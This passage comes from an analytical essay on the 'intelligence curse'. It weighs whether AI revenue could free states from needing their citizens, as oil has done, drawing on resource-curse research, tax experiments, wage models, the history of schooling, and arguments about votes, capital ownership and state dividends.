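| 1981–2002, over $500 of oil per person | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Over 22 years, a constant 3.70% yearly chance of a transition amounts to a 56% chance of at least one, while a constant 1.56% yearly chance amounts to 29%.

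Andersen and Ross also criticised Haber and Menaldo for drawing conclusions from resource-rich countries alone. Those countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised much faster, so the improvement does not show that oil was harmless to democracy.

Andersen and Ross's result holds up under country fixed effects, at least from the early 1980s, but its size depends heavily on the year they choose as the turning point. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person is associated with a fall of 4.7 points over five years on a 100-point democracy scale if the turning point is 1984, but only one point if it is 1980. They say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change, because the data on its timing aren't reliable enough. They estimate that oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries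 after 1984, or about 4.5% if it affects only the authoritarian ones.

Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Dunning argues that oil can pay for public spending that the rich would otherwise have to fund, so they have less to fear from letting poor people vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this would mean that elites expect lower taxes under democracy. AI revenue seems less likely to help in this way, because the rich people who own AI would have the most to lose from taxing it.

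Ross (2013) reviewed the field in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and saw robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. This claim is narrower than the one he tested in 2001, and probably safer. Andersen and Ross also mention other studies in which oil income kept autocracies from becoming democratic but had no average effect on existing democracies.

### Experiments on taxes and participation

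Oil changes so much about a country that comparisons like these can hardly isolate the effect of taxes. A study of a tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, came closer. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) examined how residents reacted when the provincial government set out to collect property tax there in 2016. The campaign was randomly assigned across 356 neighbourhoods. For most residents it reached, this was the first time the state had registered them or asked them to pay a formal tax. In neighbourhoods with the campaign, 11.6% paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

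Weigel could not use election turnout to measure participation because Congo had postponed its elections indefinitely, and answers to survey questions about politics are often unreliable. He therefore worked with the government to create real ways for residents to take part, as he explained on a World Bank blog. They could attend town hall meetings about taxes and public spending, or submit an evaluation of the government's performance. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, an increase of 31%.

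Taking part cost the average resident the equivalent of a day's household income, and people in taxed neighbourhoods spent 43% more on it than those elsewhere. They also came to believe that the provincial government had more revenue, lost less of it and had a greater responsibility to provide public goods.

It may not matter much who collects the tax. In *Delegating Tax Collection Does Not Adversely Affect Demand for Accountability*, Ahrenshop, Bergeron and colleagues (2023) studied 101 neighbourhoods in the same city. State agents collected taxes in some neighbourhoods and local city chiefs in others. They found that people demanded no less accountability from the state where the chiefs collected taxes.

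Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) compares taxes with windfalls, which include oil revenue. In a district of Central Java, Indonesia, she used an information campaign to make some residents think of the local budget as tax money and others think of it as a windfall. Those who thought of it as tax money were more inclined to monitor the budget and to act against the politicians in office. But once residents learned more about how the government spent the money, they cared as much about misused windfalls as about misused taxes. Publishing how governments spend revenue from AI might therefore preserve some of the pressure that taxes put on them.

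These experiments support the idea that taxes lead people to demand more, and they are stronger evidence for it than Ross's comparison of countries. They don't show that governments have to meet those demands. A government that collects tax from only one property owner in nine can get by if those few stop paying, so the residents of Kananga probably had little leverage through their payments. The Kananga campaign also introduced a tax, whereas AI would take tax bills away from people who have paid them all their lives. Those people may go on expecting a say for a long time, but the experiments don't show how long.

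### Norway, Botswana, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources Curse or Blessing*, names Botswana and Norway as resource-rich economies that succeeded while others did badly. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and already had a capable civil service, working courts and an active press. It saved much of the oil money in a national fund, which Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

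Botswana was far poorer. It became independent in 1966, and geologists discovered its first big diamond deposit the following year. By 1995 its non-fuel mineral exports were about 35% of GDP, the highest share on Ross's list. Yet it has held regular elections since independence, although one party won all of them until 2024. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, in *An African Success Story* (2003), partly credit Tswana traditions that predate the diamonds, especially public assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs. They also credit capable early leaders and an elite of cattle owners that wanted secure property rights. Botswana's history suggests that even a poor country can cope with a resource boom, but that it needs some way of holding rulers to account before the money arrives.

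Oil money has had very different effects even among autocracies. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people still lived in abject poverty.

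Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most of the Gulf monarchies did. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler could always go back to repression, especially with AI to help. Their reply is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from tax revenue to fear of revolt. If Omanis got hospitals because their ruler feared them, their importance to the treasury made little difference, and AI would have to remove that fear to take away their leverage.

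Norway's example is also less reassuring than it seems. Its good institutions survived a large oil windfall, but they had the support of a population that the state still needed. Drago and Laine estimate that oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, so most of the rest still depends on people working and spending. Norwegians also still staffed the police, the ministries and the army.

### What taxes on AI profits would have to replace

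In OECD countries, personal income tax and social security contributions each bring in roughly a quarter of tax revenue. Some of the income tax falls on pensions and investments, so taxes on work probably supply a little under half of the total. Taxes on goods and services bring in around another 30%, and people pay much of that out of their wages. Corporate taxes bring in far less, an average of 11.5% of revenue in 2022 according to Drago and Laine.

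Suppose a government raises 100 in tax, of which 45 comes from work and 12 from company profits. If AI takes over half of all paid work and tax revenue from work falls in proportion, the government loses 22.5. To fill the gap, revenue from company taxes would have to rise to 34.5, nearly three times as much. If paid work disappeared, it would have to rise to 57, almost five times as much. Revenue from taxes on spending would also fall unless people found another source of income. Companies might still be able to afford this if AI made their profits grow fast enough, but the government would rely on them for much more of its revenue.

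Most employees can't withhold their income tax, because their employer deducts it before paying them, but they can stop working. The leverage people have over a government through wage taxes is therefore mostly another form of their leverage as workers, and it would disappear along with their jobs.

In their primer *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that taxes on consumption could become governments' main source of revenue as AI displaces labour. If autonomous AI systems later used up much of the economy's output themselves, taxing human consumption would no longer raise enough, and governments would need to tax the systems directly.

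Ordinary people would still pay a consumption tax, but that wouldn't necessarily give them any leverage. Suppose a government pays someone 100 a month from taxes on AI and gets 20 back in sales tax when they spend it. The government would still be 80 a month better off without them. People would have leverage as consumers only if their money came from somewhere else, such as property that the government couldn't easily take.

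### How AI income differs from oil income

Drago and Laine's comparison is about incentives, and they themselves point out several differences between AI and oil. A difference counts against their comparison only if it changes how much a government needs its people.

| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to a place | Yes | Only partly: data centres are hard to move, but models and profits are not |
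| Main owners | Governments, since the 1970s | Private companies, often foreign ones |
| Effect on other work | Displaces some of it indirectly | Could replace it directly |
| Who pays the tax | A few companies, often state-owned | Possibly a few AI companies, or many businesses that use AI |
| Supply | Runs out | Can keep growing and improving |

Ownership is the most important difference when applying the evidence about oil to AI. Today's AI developers are more like the Seven Sisters than like a national oil company, because the profits go first to shareholders. According to Andersen and Ross, oil did little harm to democracy under that arrangement, and became harmful once governments took the profits. A government would therefore need to tax AI heavily, or own it, before the country resembled a modern oil state. Until then, the power that people lose might go to the companies, a possibility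 that research on oil and democracy doesn't really address.

Governments could take over the oil industry partly because nobody can move an oil field. A government could seize a data centre too, but the chips inside would be out of date within a few years, and the company could run copies of its models elsewhere. Companies can also build their next data centre in a country with lower taxes. This makes it harder for any one government, especially a small one, to fund itself from AI. Large countries with plenty of electricity, chip factories or customers would be in a stronger position.

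If a few companies came to pay most of the tax, they would gain the leverage that taxpayers lost. In the example above, a company that paid 30 of the government's 100 could do more damage by leaving than half the workforce could by striking, which would cost the government 22.5 if the strikers' taxes stopped. The government might then serve the company's interests faithfully. Oil-rich governments avoided this problem by taking ownership, so their history is a poor guide to how a government would treat its people while it depended on a private company that could leave.

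Large rents from AI aren't guaranteed either. Oil earns rent because it is scarce and some fields are cheap to exploit. For many years, exporting countries also kept prices up by agreeing to limit supply. If many companies offer similar AI systems, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running them. The gains would go to the businesses and customers that use AI, and governments would have to collect tax from thousands of firms rather than a handful. No single company would have much leverage over the government, but workers who had lost their jobs wouldn't regain the leverage they once had.

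AI looks considerably worse than oil in how much work it could displace. An oil boom can hurt other industries by pushing up the exchange rate, a problem known as "Dutch disease" that Ploeg discusses, but it leaves most jobs to people, including those in the government and the army. The closest parallel to labour-replacing AI may be the foreign workers who do most of the private-sector work in Kuwait and Qatar. Citizens there have lost much of their importance as workers, and they live comfortably but have limited political power. But the ruling families still need loyal citizens to staff the police and the ministries, and AI might take those jobs too.

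Drago and Laine add that AI won't run out. Oil states have a reason to prepare for the end of oil by educating people and building other industries, as Saudi Arabia has been trying to do. A government living off AI would have no such reason. This seems right, although a government might still worry about a foreign competitor with better AI.

### Which states the comparison fits

The oil evidence applies best to autocracies whose governments own the AI industry or can take most of its profits. Oil income has probably helped autocratic governments stay in power since about 1980, and AI income could plausibly do the same. It might help them more, because AI could also do the work of the officials and police whom oil-funded governments still have to hire.

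An autocracy that buys its AI from foreign companies could lose the taxes on its people's wages without gaining any rents to replace them, which no oil exporter has had to face. Its government might then depend more on whoever still earned money, or it might become too poor to do much for anybody. The research on oil gives no reason to expect that it would become more secure.

The record of established democracies is fairly encouraging. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy beforehand did not. As in Norway, however, people in these countries kept working and paying taxes. They are therefore good evidence that a democracy can handle AI profits as a large addition to its income, but no oil state is comparable to a democracy in which hardly anyone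 earns a wage.

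## Why firms and states might stop investing in people

Employers would have to stop hiring before hardly anyone in a rich country earned a wage. Drago and Laine describe how this could happen in a large office-based company, pictured as a pyramid with many junior employees at the bottom and a few executives at the top. They focus on office work because they expect AI to master it before capable robots arrive.

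### From the bottom of the company upwards

A company like this hires graduates every year to do its simplest tasks and to train as future managers, some of whom will replace those who retire or leave. Once AI agents can do entry-level work much more cheaply, the company no longer needs graduates for it. Drago and Laine think most companies will then hire fewer people rather than sack their junior staff, because the agents will still make mistakes and mass dismissals look bad.

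When better agents arrive, the company stops hiring at entry level altogether. The next generation of agents works better without interruptions from junior employees. The company now has many people it could do without, and it uses a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to let them go. Shareholders press for further savings, and AI takes over middle management. Eventually only the top executives remain, and a few boards might decide to replace them too. Drago and Laine call this last step their most speculative, and say that long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might give human chief executives an advantage.

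Competition drives each step, because a manager who likes the staff can keep them only until rivals with lower costs take the customers. Regulation, unions, sceptical investors or expensive AI could slow this down, and industries that sell prestige or personal relationships might keep their staff longer than software companies.

The early steps are easier to believe than the later ones. Drago and Laine point to layoffs and smaller intakes of analysts as signs that the process had begun by 2025. These signs fit the first step but don't show whether the rest will follow. A company that stops hiring graduates will run short of experienced managers ten or fifteen years later, unless AI can do their work by then. If it can't, the managers who trained before the cuts will be scarce and have more leverage than they do now.

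### Training for jobs that may disappear

People may stop learning job skills before AI can do those jobs. Suppose a course costs $50,000 and adds $5,000 a year to a graduate's pay. Ignoring interest, a student needs ten years in the job to break even. If she expects AI to take over the job in eight years, she won't enrol, even if that actually takes fifteen.

Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment" and expect employers to reason the same way about training their staff. Employers would spend the money on AI instead, which would bring automation closer and make training look even less worthwhile. Rising pay can slow this cycle, because if few people train as surgeons, surgeons will earn more and the training may be worthwhile even for a short career. But higher pay also makes automating surgery more profitable.

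A company can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers must pay social security contributions for their staff and follow rules on minimum wages and safety. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues saw few equivalent costs for AI. A worker who costs $60,000 including payroll taxes will lose out to a $55,000 AI system that does the same job, even if the worker receives only $50,000.

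### When money can buy any skill

The next step in the series grew out of Laine's 2024 essay and concerns capital. Drago and Laine use the term for factories, data centres and software, as well as the money to pay for them. Rich people and companies often struggle to turn money into results today because they need talented people to do it. Talent is rare and hard for anyone who lacks it to recognise, and many of the best people care more about their own projects than about pay. This is why investors bet large sums on the founders of tiny companies.

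Labour-replacing AI would remove the obstacles to hiring talent. Once an AI system proves to be a first-rate researcher, anyone who can afford the computing can run a copy of it. Competition between copies would push down the price of their work, and an AI system capable of advanced mathematics would also do tedious work such as checking code. People who start without money would then find it much harder to gain power.

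Drago and Laine consider the usual ways outsiders get ahead. Entrepreneurs may do well for a while with AI's help, but an investment fund could eventually run hundreds of AI start-ups without any founders. Scientists would soon fall behind AI in fields where answers are easy to check. A thinker with a new political philosophy would struggle to stand out among thousands written by AI. Politics might change least, since most voters probably want human politicians, and politicians set the rules. It is unclear whether coups would become easier, because an AI army would need fewer people to go along with a plot, but its software could also restrict who can give it orders.

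Redistribution could reopen some of these routes. Drago and Laine doubt that it will happen by choice. They rely on *The Great Leveler*, a history in which Walter Scheidel attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. They acknowledge that a new political movement might succeed where others failed, perhaps because people without jobs would have more time for politics. In their best case, society resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but nobody without a lot of capital can change much.

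This part of the argument is mostly about exceptional people. The chance that a nurse will one day found a company adds little to her leverage over a hospital. The loss of such routes would still affect her if, as Drago and Laine believe, people who already hold power rarely push for big changes. The argument also assumes that owners keep control of their property and their AI systems, which Kulveit and colleagues don't assume.

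### How wages could rise and then collapse

The series assumes that AI replaces human labour almost completely. In an essay that he and Laine later expanded into the series, Drago gave a more than 90% chance that AI would outperform people at most economically valuable work within 20 years. He expected society to be stuck with the result one to five years after such AI became cheap, reliable and widely available.

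How completely AI replaces people matters a great deal, because partial automation can raise wages. Both 2025 works draw on a simulation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues adapt for a figure, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

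A small model with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Let *φ* be the share of tasks that only people can do, *L* the number of workers and *K* the number of machines. Each machine is as good as one worker at the tasks it can do. Output needs every kind of task, and more of one can only partly make up for less of another. A standard formula for this situation, with what economists call an elasticity of substitution of one half, gives output *Y* as

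1/*Y* = (1 − *φ*)²/*K* + *φ*²/*L*.

The wage is what one extra worker adds to output, which works out as (*φY*/*L*)². With 100 workers throughout, the results are as follows.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 25% | 600 | 640 | 2.56 | 40% |
| 5% | 1,900 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 5% | 9,500 | 8,333 | 17.36 | 21% |

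When the human share of tasks falls from 50% to 25%, wages more than double. The company has so many machines by then that the remaining human tasks limit its output, so an extra worker adds a lot. When the share falls to 5%, the same 100 people crowd into a few tasks, and an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine would. Output is three times as high as in the previous row, but the wage is 61% lower. If AI took over the remaining tasks too, people could earn only what a machine earned for the same work.

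In the last row, automation stops at 95% of tasks while companies go on building machines. People become the bottleneck again and their wages soar. Drago and Laine mention a similar scenario from Korinek and Suh's paper, in which the share of tasks left to people falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop steeply before recovering. Whether wages stay low therefore depends heavily on whether any essential task still requires people.

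In the model, wages are also a poor guide to leverage. If half the workers strike, output falls by a third in the first row but by only about 5% in the third. If all of them strike, output falls to zero in either case, because nobody else can do the remaining tasks. Workers who receive 5% of output could therefore still stop all of it, provided that almost everyone walked out. Figures for wages, labour's share of output, employment and companies' use of AI all measure displacement rather than lost leverage.

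### Comparative advantage and the last human jobs

Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to expect that people will still have work even if AI is better at everything. A lawyer may type faster than her secretary, but she still employs him because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't bill. The same could apply to AI. If computing time is scarce and worth much more for designing drugs than for tutoring children, it will go to drug design, and human tutors will keep their jobs.

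Comparative advantage ensures that people have something useful to do, but it doesn't ensure a wage that anyone can live on. Suppose a tutor achieves half as much in an hour as an AI system. If an hour of AI costs $100 because drug companies compete for the same chips, the tutor can charge up to $50 an hour. If chipmakers then produce so many chips that the price falls to $1, the tutor can charge only 50 cents. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him partly because her own time is limited, whereas the supply of AI can grow as more chips are made.

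Drago and Laine cite three reasons the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gives for why wages could fall this far. If AI greatly increases the supply of labour, capital becomes scarce by comparison, and each additional worker contributes less. The supply of land can't grow with the rest of the economy, so landowners may take an increasing share of output. AI can also run on fewer resources than people, who need to eat. Barnett's personal guess is that there is a roughly one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. He doesn't put the first estimate higher because he is tentatively optimistic that technology will keep complementing human work for a while.

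A different objection is that people will always want humans for certain jobs. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that demand for teachers isn't enough if nobody has a reason to fund schools. This seems to overlook that parents with money from shares or state payments could hire a teacher themselves, and the teacher could then spend that income on other people's work, such as a gardener's.

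However, the objection is a stronger argument that people would keep their jobs than that they would keep their leverage. Parents, teachers and gardeners could work for one another in an economy of their own, but a government funded by AI companies would lose nothing it needed if they all stopped, so they would have little bargaining power over the state.

### Richer with less influence, or poor in a rich economy

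People's living standards will depend on whether they have another source of income and on what they need to buy. Suppose people receive 60 of an economy's total income of 100, and years later they receive 90 of 1,000. They are 50% better off, but their share has fallen from 60% to 9%, so companies have much less reason to produce what people want. In this case of relative disempowerment, growth figures would look excellent, and most people might not notice anything wrong.

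Now suppose that housing, food and energy used to cost people 40, and AI companies bid up the price of land and power until they cost 100. People whose incomes have risen to 90 can no longer afford them, which is absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive if other customers paid better. Some things could stay very cheap, so people might have unlimited virtual entertainment but be unable to afford a home.

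Companies would still want people as customers for a while after they stopped hiring them. But customers who have lost their jobs spend less, and Drago and Laine expect most companies that sell to the public, including cafés and marketing firms, to fade away. Demand would then come mostly from other companies and the very rich, who might want colonies on Mars or protection from everyone else. Landlords and energy suppliers would do better, because their customers would include data centres, robot factories and the people who own them.

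Relative disempowerment seems more plausible than absolute disempowerment in the near term, since incomes can grow for a long time while people's share of the economy shrinks. It is also harder to detect, because rising living standards would be good evidence against absolute disempowerment but very little evidence against relative disempowerment. Testing the argument therefore requires looking at who decides what the economy produces.

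### Why states might cut schools and welfare

Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to companies and states. Technology companies offered free meals and laundry as well as high salaries because they badly needed programmers. States build schools and roads, run honest courts and protect free speech because these tend to make people more productive, and productive people pay more tax. Even welfare can pay for itself this way, because a safety net encourages people to take risks such as starting a business.

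If AI replaced these people, investing in them would no longer bring an economic return. A government would gain more by helping AI companies build better systems than by educating children whom nobody would employ. Drago and Laine also expect countries to compete for AI companies, so a country that taxed those companies heavily to support its population could fall behind. Governments might still keep schools open because of votes and threats of revolt, even if education no longer brought an economic return.

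Cultures and institutions also change slowly, so a government might keep investing in people out of habit. Drago and Laine reply that competition between states weakens such habits in the long run. They draw on a model from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues, in which technology determines which kinds of society are possible, but only those that can compete with other states survive. A new technology usually makes life better, but if it gives harsh societies a big enough advantage, kinder ones may have to copy them or be outcompeted.

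Bronze seems to have let a small elite in chariots dominate everyone else, because it made excellent weapons but was too scarce to arm more than a few people. Iron was more plentiful, so rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and inequality fell. An army of AI-controlled drones might again let a small elite dominate everyone else, much as in the Bronze Age.

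The example is about who fights rather than who works, so it supports the political version of the leverage argument more than the economic one. It also explains cuts to schools less convincingly. If schools cost 5 in an economy of 100, and the economy grows to 1,000 while their cost stays the same, closing them would save only 0.5% of output, so a rival that did so would gain very little. Drago and Laine are right that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point, but it doesn't follow that a state would have to make every small saving to survive.

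### Skilled workers or obedient subjects

The history of schooling offers a test of whether states invested in people because they needed them. Galor and Moav (2006) argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that industrialists in nineteenth-century Europe supported public education because it made their capital more profitable. Better machines needed more skilled workers, and one brilliant worker couldn't replace a thousand competent ones, so skills had to be spread widely. Poor families couldn't borrow to pay for school, and no single employer wanted to pay either. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who set up schools would do so "in order that others may reap the benefit".

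The timing in England fits this account quite well. Early factory work required little education, and in 1841 fewer than 5% of male workers had jobs that strictly required literacy. Industry then began to need more skilled workers, and British manufacturers were alarmed when they led in only 10 of 90 classes at the Paris Exhibition of 1867. Parliament made the state responsible for universal elementary education in 1870. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and 74% in 1900.

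The working class became the majority in most industrial counties only after the reform of 1884, which makes it less likely that voters forced this on the industrialists. Galor and Moav also found that members of Parliament from counties with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to support the Balfour Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. This is consistent with the theory, although those counties may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote.

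If elites invest in people because they need them, elites who need skilled workers less should spend less on schools. Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2008), in *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions*, found that places in the United States with more concentrated landownership spent less on education at the beginning of the twentieth century. They argue that concentrated landownership held back public schooling. In Galor and Moav's theory, landowners had less reason to support schooling because they gained less than industrialists from an educated workforce. This is probably the closest historical parallel to the AI argument, because it concerns powerful people who had less use for educated workers.

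Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) gives a different explanation of why governments first built schools. In most of Europe and Latin America, they did so before their countries became democracies, and in several cases before they industrialized. Prussia was a pioneer while its economy was still agricultural, and England lagged behind much of the continent even though it led the Industrial Revolution. She argues that elites turned to mass schooling after violent uprisings frightened them, hoping to teach the next generation to obey.

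She tested this with primary school enrolment figures from 40 countries between 1828 and 2015, comparing countries that went through a civil war with countries that had not yet had one. In the 12 cases where the country was undemocratic before, during and after the war, about 20% of children were in primary school just before it began. Twenty years later, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than the comparison suggests it would have been without the war. Banking crises had no such effect, so the increase doesn't seem to follow from crises in general.

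In a separate study of Chile, Paglayan found that after the civil war of 1859 the government expanded schooling mainly in the provinces that had rebelled. Neither industrial plans nor a wish to appease the rebels explained this. After the war, politicians argued more often that schools would improve the morals of the masses. She admits that her comparison between countries can't rule out the effects of other events that happened to follow the wars. Enrolment depends on whether parents send their children to school as well as on what governments provide.

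The two sides also interpret Frederick II of Prussia differently. He worried that village children who learned too much would run off to the cities to become secretaries. Galor and Moav think this shows he knew education was more useful in the urban economy, while Paglayan thinks it shows he wanted schools to keep peasants content where they were. Her reading fits his policy better, since he made rural schooling compulsory despite this worry and wanted it to produce people who would not steal or murder.

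Both accounts are probably right about different periods. Galor and Moav accept that religion, social control and military efficiency explain much early schooling, and claim only that industry's need for skills became the main driver later in the nineteenth century. Paglayan accepts that industrial plans mattered in the Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asia in the 1950s. She has since developed her argument in a book which, according to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025), presents internal conflict as a more consistent predictor of school expansion than industrialisation, democratisation or wars between states.

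The United States fits her theory poorly. As Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out, almost all white American men could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public schools took off. The American Civil War also did not lead to the centralised school-building that followed internal conflicts elsewhere. Voters may have mattered more in the United States than industrialists or frightened elites.

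This dispute affects a citation in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which says that universal public education can be understood as a necessary response to the state's dependence on its citizens, and cites Paglayan in support. Her article does show rulers worrying about what the population might do to them, and a state that fears revolt depends on its people to obey. But she says explicitly that the Chilean government was not making a concession, and that schools for the poor often aimed to make them accept their place. The article therefore doesn't support the idea that states became more responsive to people because they needed them. Galor and Moav's work would have been a better source for the claim that states educated people because their economies needed skilled workers.

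AI's effect on schooling also depends on why governments fund it. If they fund schools to produce skills, they will lose interest once AI has those skills. If they fund schools to keep order, mass unemployment could at first lead them to spend more, because they would have more reason to fear unrest. That spending might last until surveillance or persuasive AI could keep order more cheaply, but the lessons might mostly teach respect for authority. A government could therefore keep every school open for years after it stopped needing educated people, without doing pupils much good.

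## Whether votes, property and transfers can replace lost leverage

Rich democracies already spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Retired people do little paid work and most will never do more, yet they receive pensions, health care and plenty of attention from politicians. If votes, property or state payments can protect people without leverage, the last step in the argument fails, because AI could take over nearly everyone's work without institutions abandoning anyone.

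### Voting without economic weight

Since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension almost every year by the rise in prices, the rise in wages or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Pensioners can't strike, but millions of them vote. This gives them a kind of leverage, because a politician who loses their votes may lose office. Unlike a ruler's need for soldiers, however, the need for votes is created by law, and it exists only if somebody will remove a ruler who loses an election.

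Drago and Laine think a stable, effective democracy could override the incentives that come with capital, and they expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to succumb to the intelligence curse. But they don't think institutions alone would withstand it for long.

One reply to the pensioner example is that pensioners live among people whose work is still in demand. Workers expect to retire one day, and many would have to support their parents if pensions stopped. In the United States, payroll taxes fund Social Security, so workers tend to think they have paid for their pensions. A government that wanted to ignore an election would need police officers and soldiers, who have parents and pensions of their own. Pensions and universal suffrage also arose when states and employers needed most adults, and nobody knows whether they would last if that need ended.

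The treatment of unemployed people is a rough test of this reply. They can vote too, but most voters with jobs don't expect to be unemployed for long. Between 2016 and 2020, the British government froze most benefits for people of working age while the state pension kept rising. This fits the idea that pensioners benefit from their ties to workers, but it could equally be because unemployed people are fewer and vote less. If AI displaced most workers, the unemployed would be a majority of the electorate. Their voting strength would then be closer to that of pensioners than to that of today's unemployed, but they would have few workers left to side with them.

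Large groups have lost the vote before. Black men in Louisiana voted in great numbers after the Civil War, but the state's 1898 constitution removed nearly all of them from the electoral rolls within a few years. Landowners still needed their labour, but that did not protect their votes. Federal troops had stopped protecting their rights two decades earlier, and nobody else with enough force was willing to do so.

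Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to matter less in two ways. First, a state that gets less tax and less work from its citizens loses less by rolling back their rights. Second, elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. Oversight boards might then need more AI systems to check the ones politicians use.

Lost leverage makes it easier for governments to roll back rights, but it isn't why a government that relied on AI advisers might fail to understand its own policies. That could happen even if the government still wanted to please voters. Good AI advisers could also make laws easier to understand than they are now. Drago and Laine suggest a public platform that would work out which companies had lobbied for a bill and what changes they probably wanted.

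Votes could protect people for a long time in a country where humans still ran the police, the courts and the tax office. If software did those jobs, whoever controlled the software could decide whether to accept an election defeat.

### Living as shareholders

Many retired people live partly on savings, and some people hope that everyone could live this way by owning the AI economy and collecting the profits, even if they contributed no work. Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, accepts that this may be the best outcome from a purely human point of view, but doubts that a competitive economy would produce it by default.

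He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so they seemed well placed to profit. Yet within one or two centuries they had at most a minor role, and in some countries this happened without any violence.

Millidge gives several reasons. Capital shifted from farmland with steady rents to factories and infrastructure that could grow much faster. Landowners faced costs in switching and did not understand the new businesses well. AI might likewise make computing power or AI systems far more valuable than today's property.

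Buying a share of everything would solve this problem, but he argues that this is very hard. An index fund mostly holds large, established companies, whereas most growth in an economic revolution happens in new ones. Even today, nobody can buy a share in every Silicon Valley start-up. The most successful new companies may also need little outside money, because they can reinvest their profits, as many early industrialists did after starting with one factory or mine.

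Owners could get richer while their share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people own established companies worth 99, which grow by 3% a year. New companies owned by somebody else start out worth 1 and grow by 15% a year. After 50 years, the established companies are worth 434 and the new ones 1,084. People are more than four times as rich as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 99% to 29%. They could have owned all of it by buying the new companies for 1 at the start, if they had known which ones to buy and the founders had agreed to sell.

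Millidge adds that owners would have to capture all the gains from growth to keep full control. Even a monopolist can't do this without knowing the most each customer would pay. In a fast-changing economy, investors would often misjudge what something was worth, and some of the gains would go to whoever they traded with.

One reader of the post objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only surviving families and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Nobody gave figures on what happened to a typical aristocrat. The two sides were also partly discussing different things, since a family can keep its fortune after its class has lost most of its power, and an ordinary household might be quite happy with that result.

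British history only partly supports Millidge's reasons. Some aristocrats invested early and successfully, including the Duke of Bridgewater, whose canal began carrying coal from his mines in 1761. Cheap imported grain reduced farm rents from the 1870s, which fits the point about changing forms of capital. But Parliament also raised taxes on large inheritances in 1894 and, in 1911, took away the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. Property rights last only as long as a state upholds them. Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, consider the possibility that humans competing with AI would be too weak to defend their property rights.

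A better answer to Millidge is that the comparison with aristocrats depends on whether AI systems are aligned. Aristocrats had to deal with industrialists and managers who had interests of their own. AI systems that faithfully served their owners could find the new companies for them, judge their value and bargain on equal terms. One reader compared this to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. In that case people would probably keep most of the capital, as long as nobody took it by force. Millidge's argument is therefore much stronger if alignment fails, or if loyal AI systems can't compete with others.

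Property would protect only the people who had some, and the poorer half of American households own hardly any shares. The laws that protect small shareholders also protect the fortunes of the very rich, so a government would find it hard to seize small holdings without alarming large owners. But large owners could still rewrite company rules in their own favour, and a family with a few shares in a fund would have little say in what any company did.

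### A household on a state dividend

People without property would need income from the state. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that redistribution could keep people comfortable, but they object that people who no longer influence the economy would come to depend on the state, which would gain leverage over them just as it had less reason to look after them.

Consider a couple with one child. They earn $60,000 a year, pay $15,000 in tax and receive $3,000 in child benefit, which leaves them $48,000. AI then replaces both of their jobs, and the government pays the family a tax-free dividend of $60,000 instead. They are 25% better off. Leaving out sales taxes, the change looks like this:

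| | Household with jobs | Household on a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Income after tax and benefits | $48,000 | $60,000 |
| Amount the government could stop paying | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| Tax the government loses if the couple stop working | $15,000 | Nothing |
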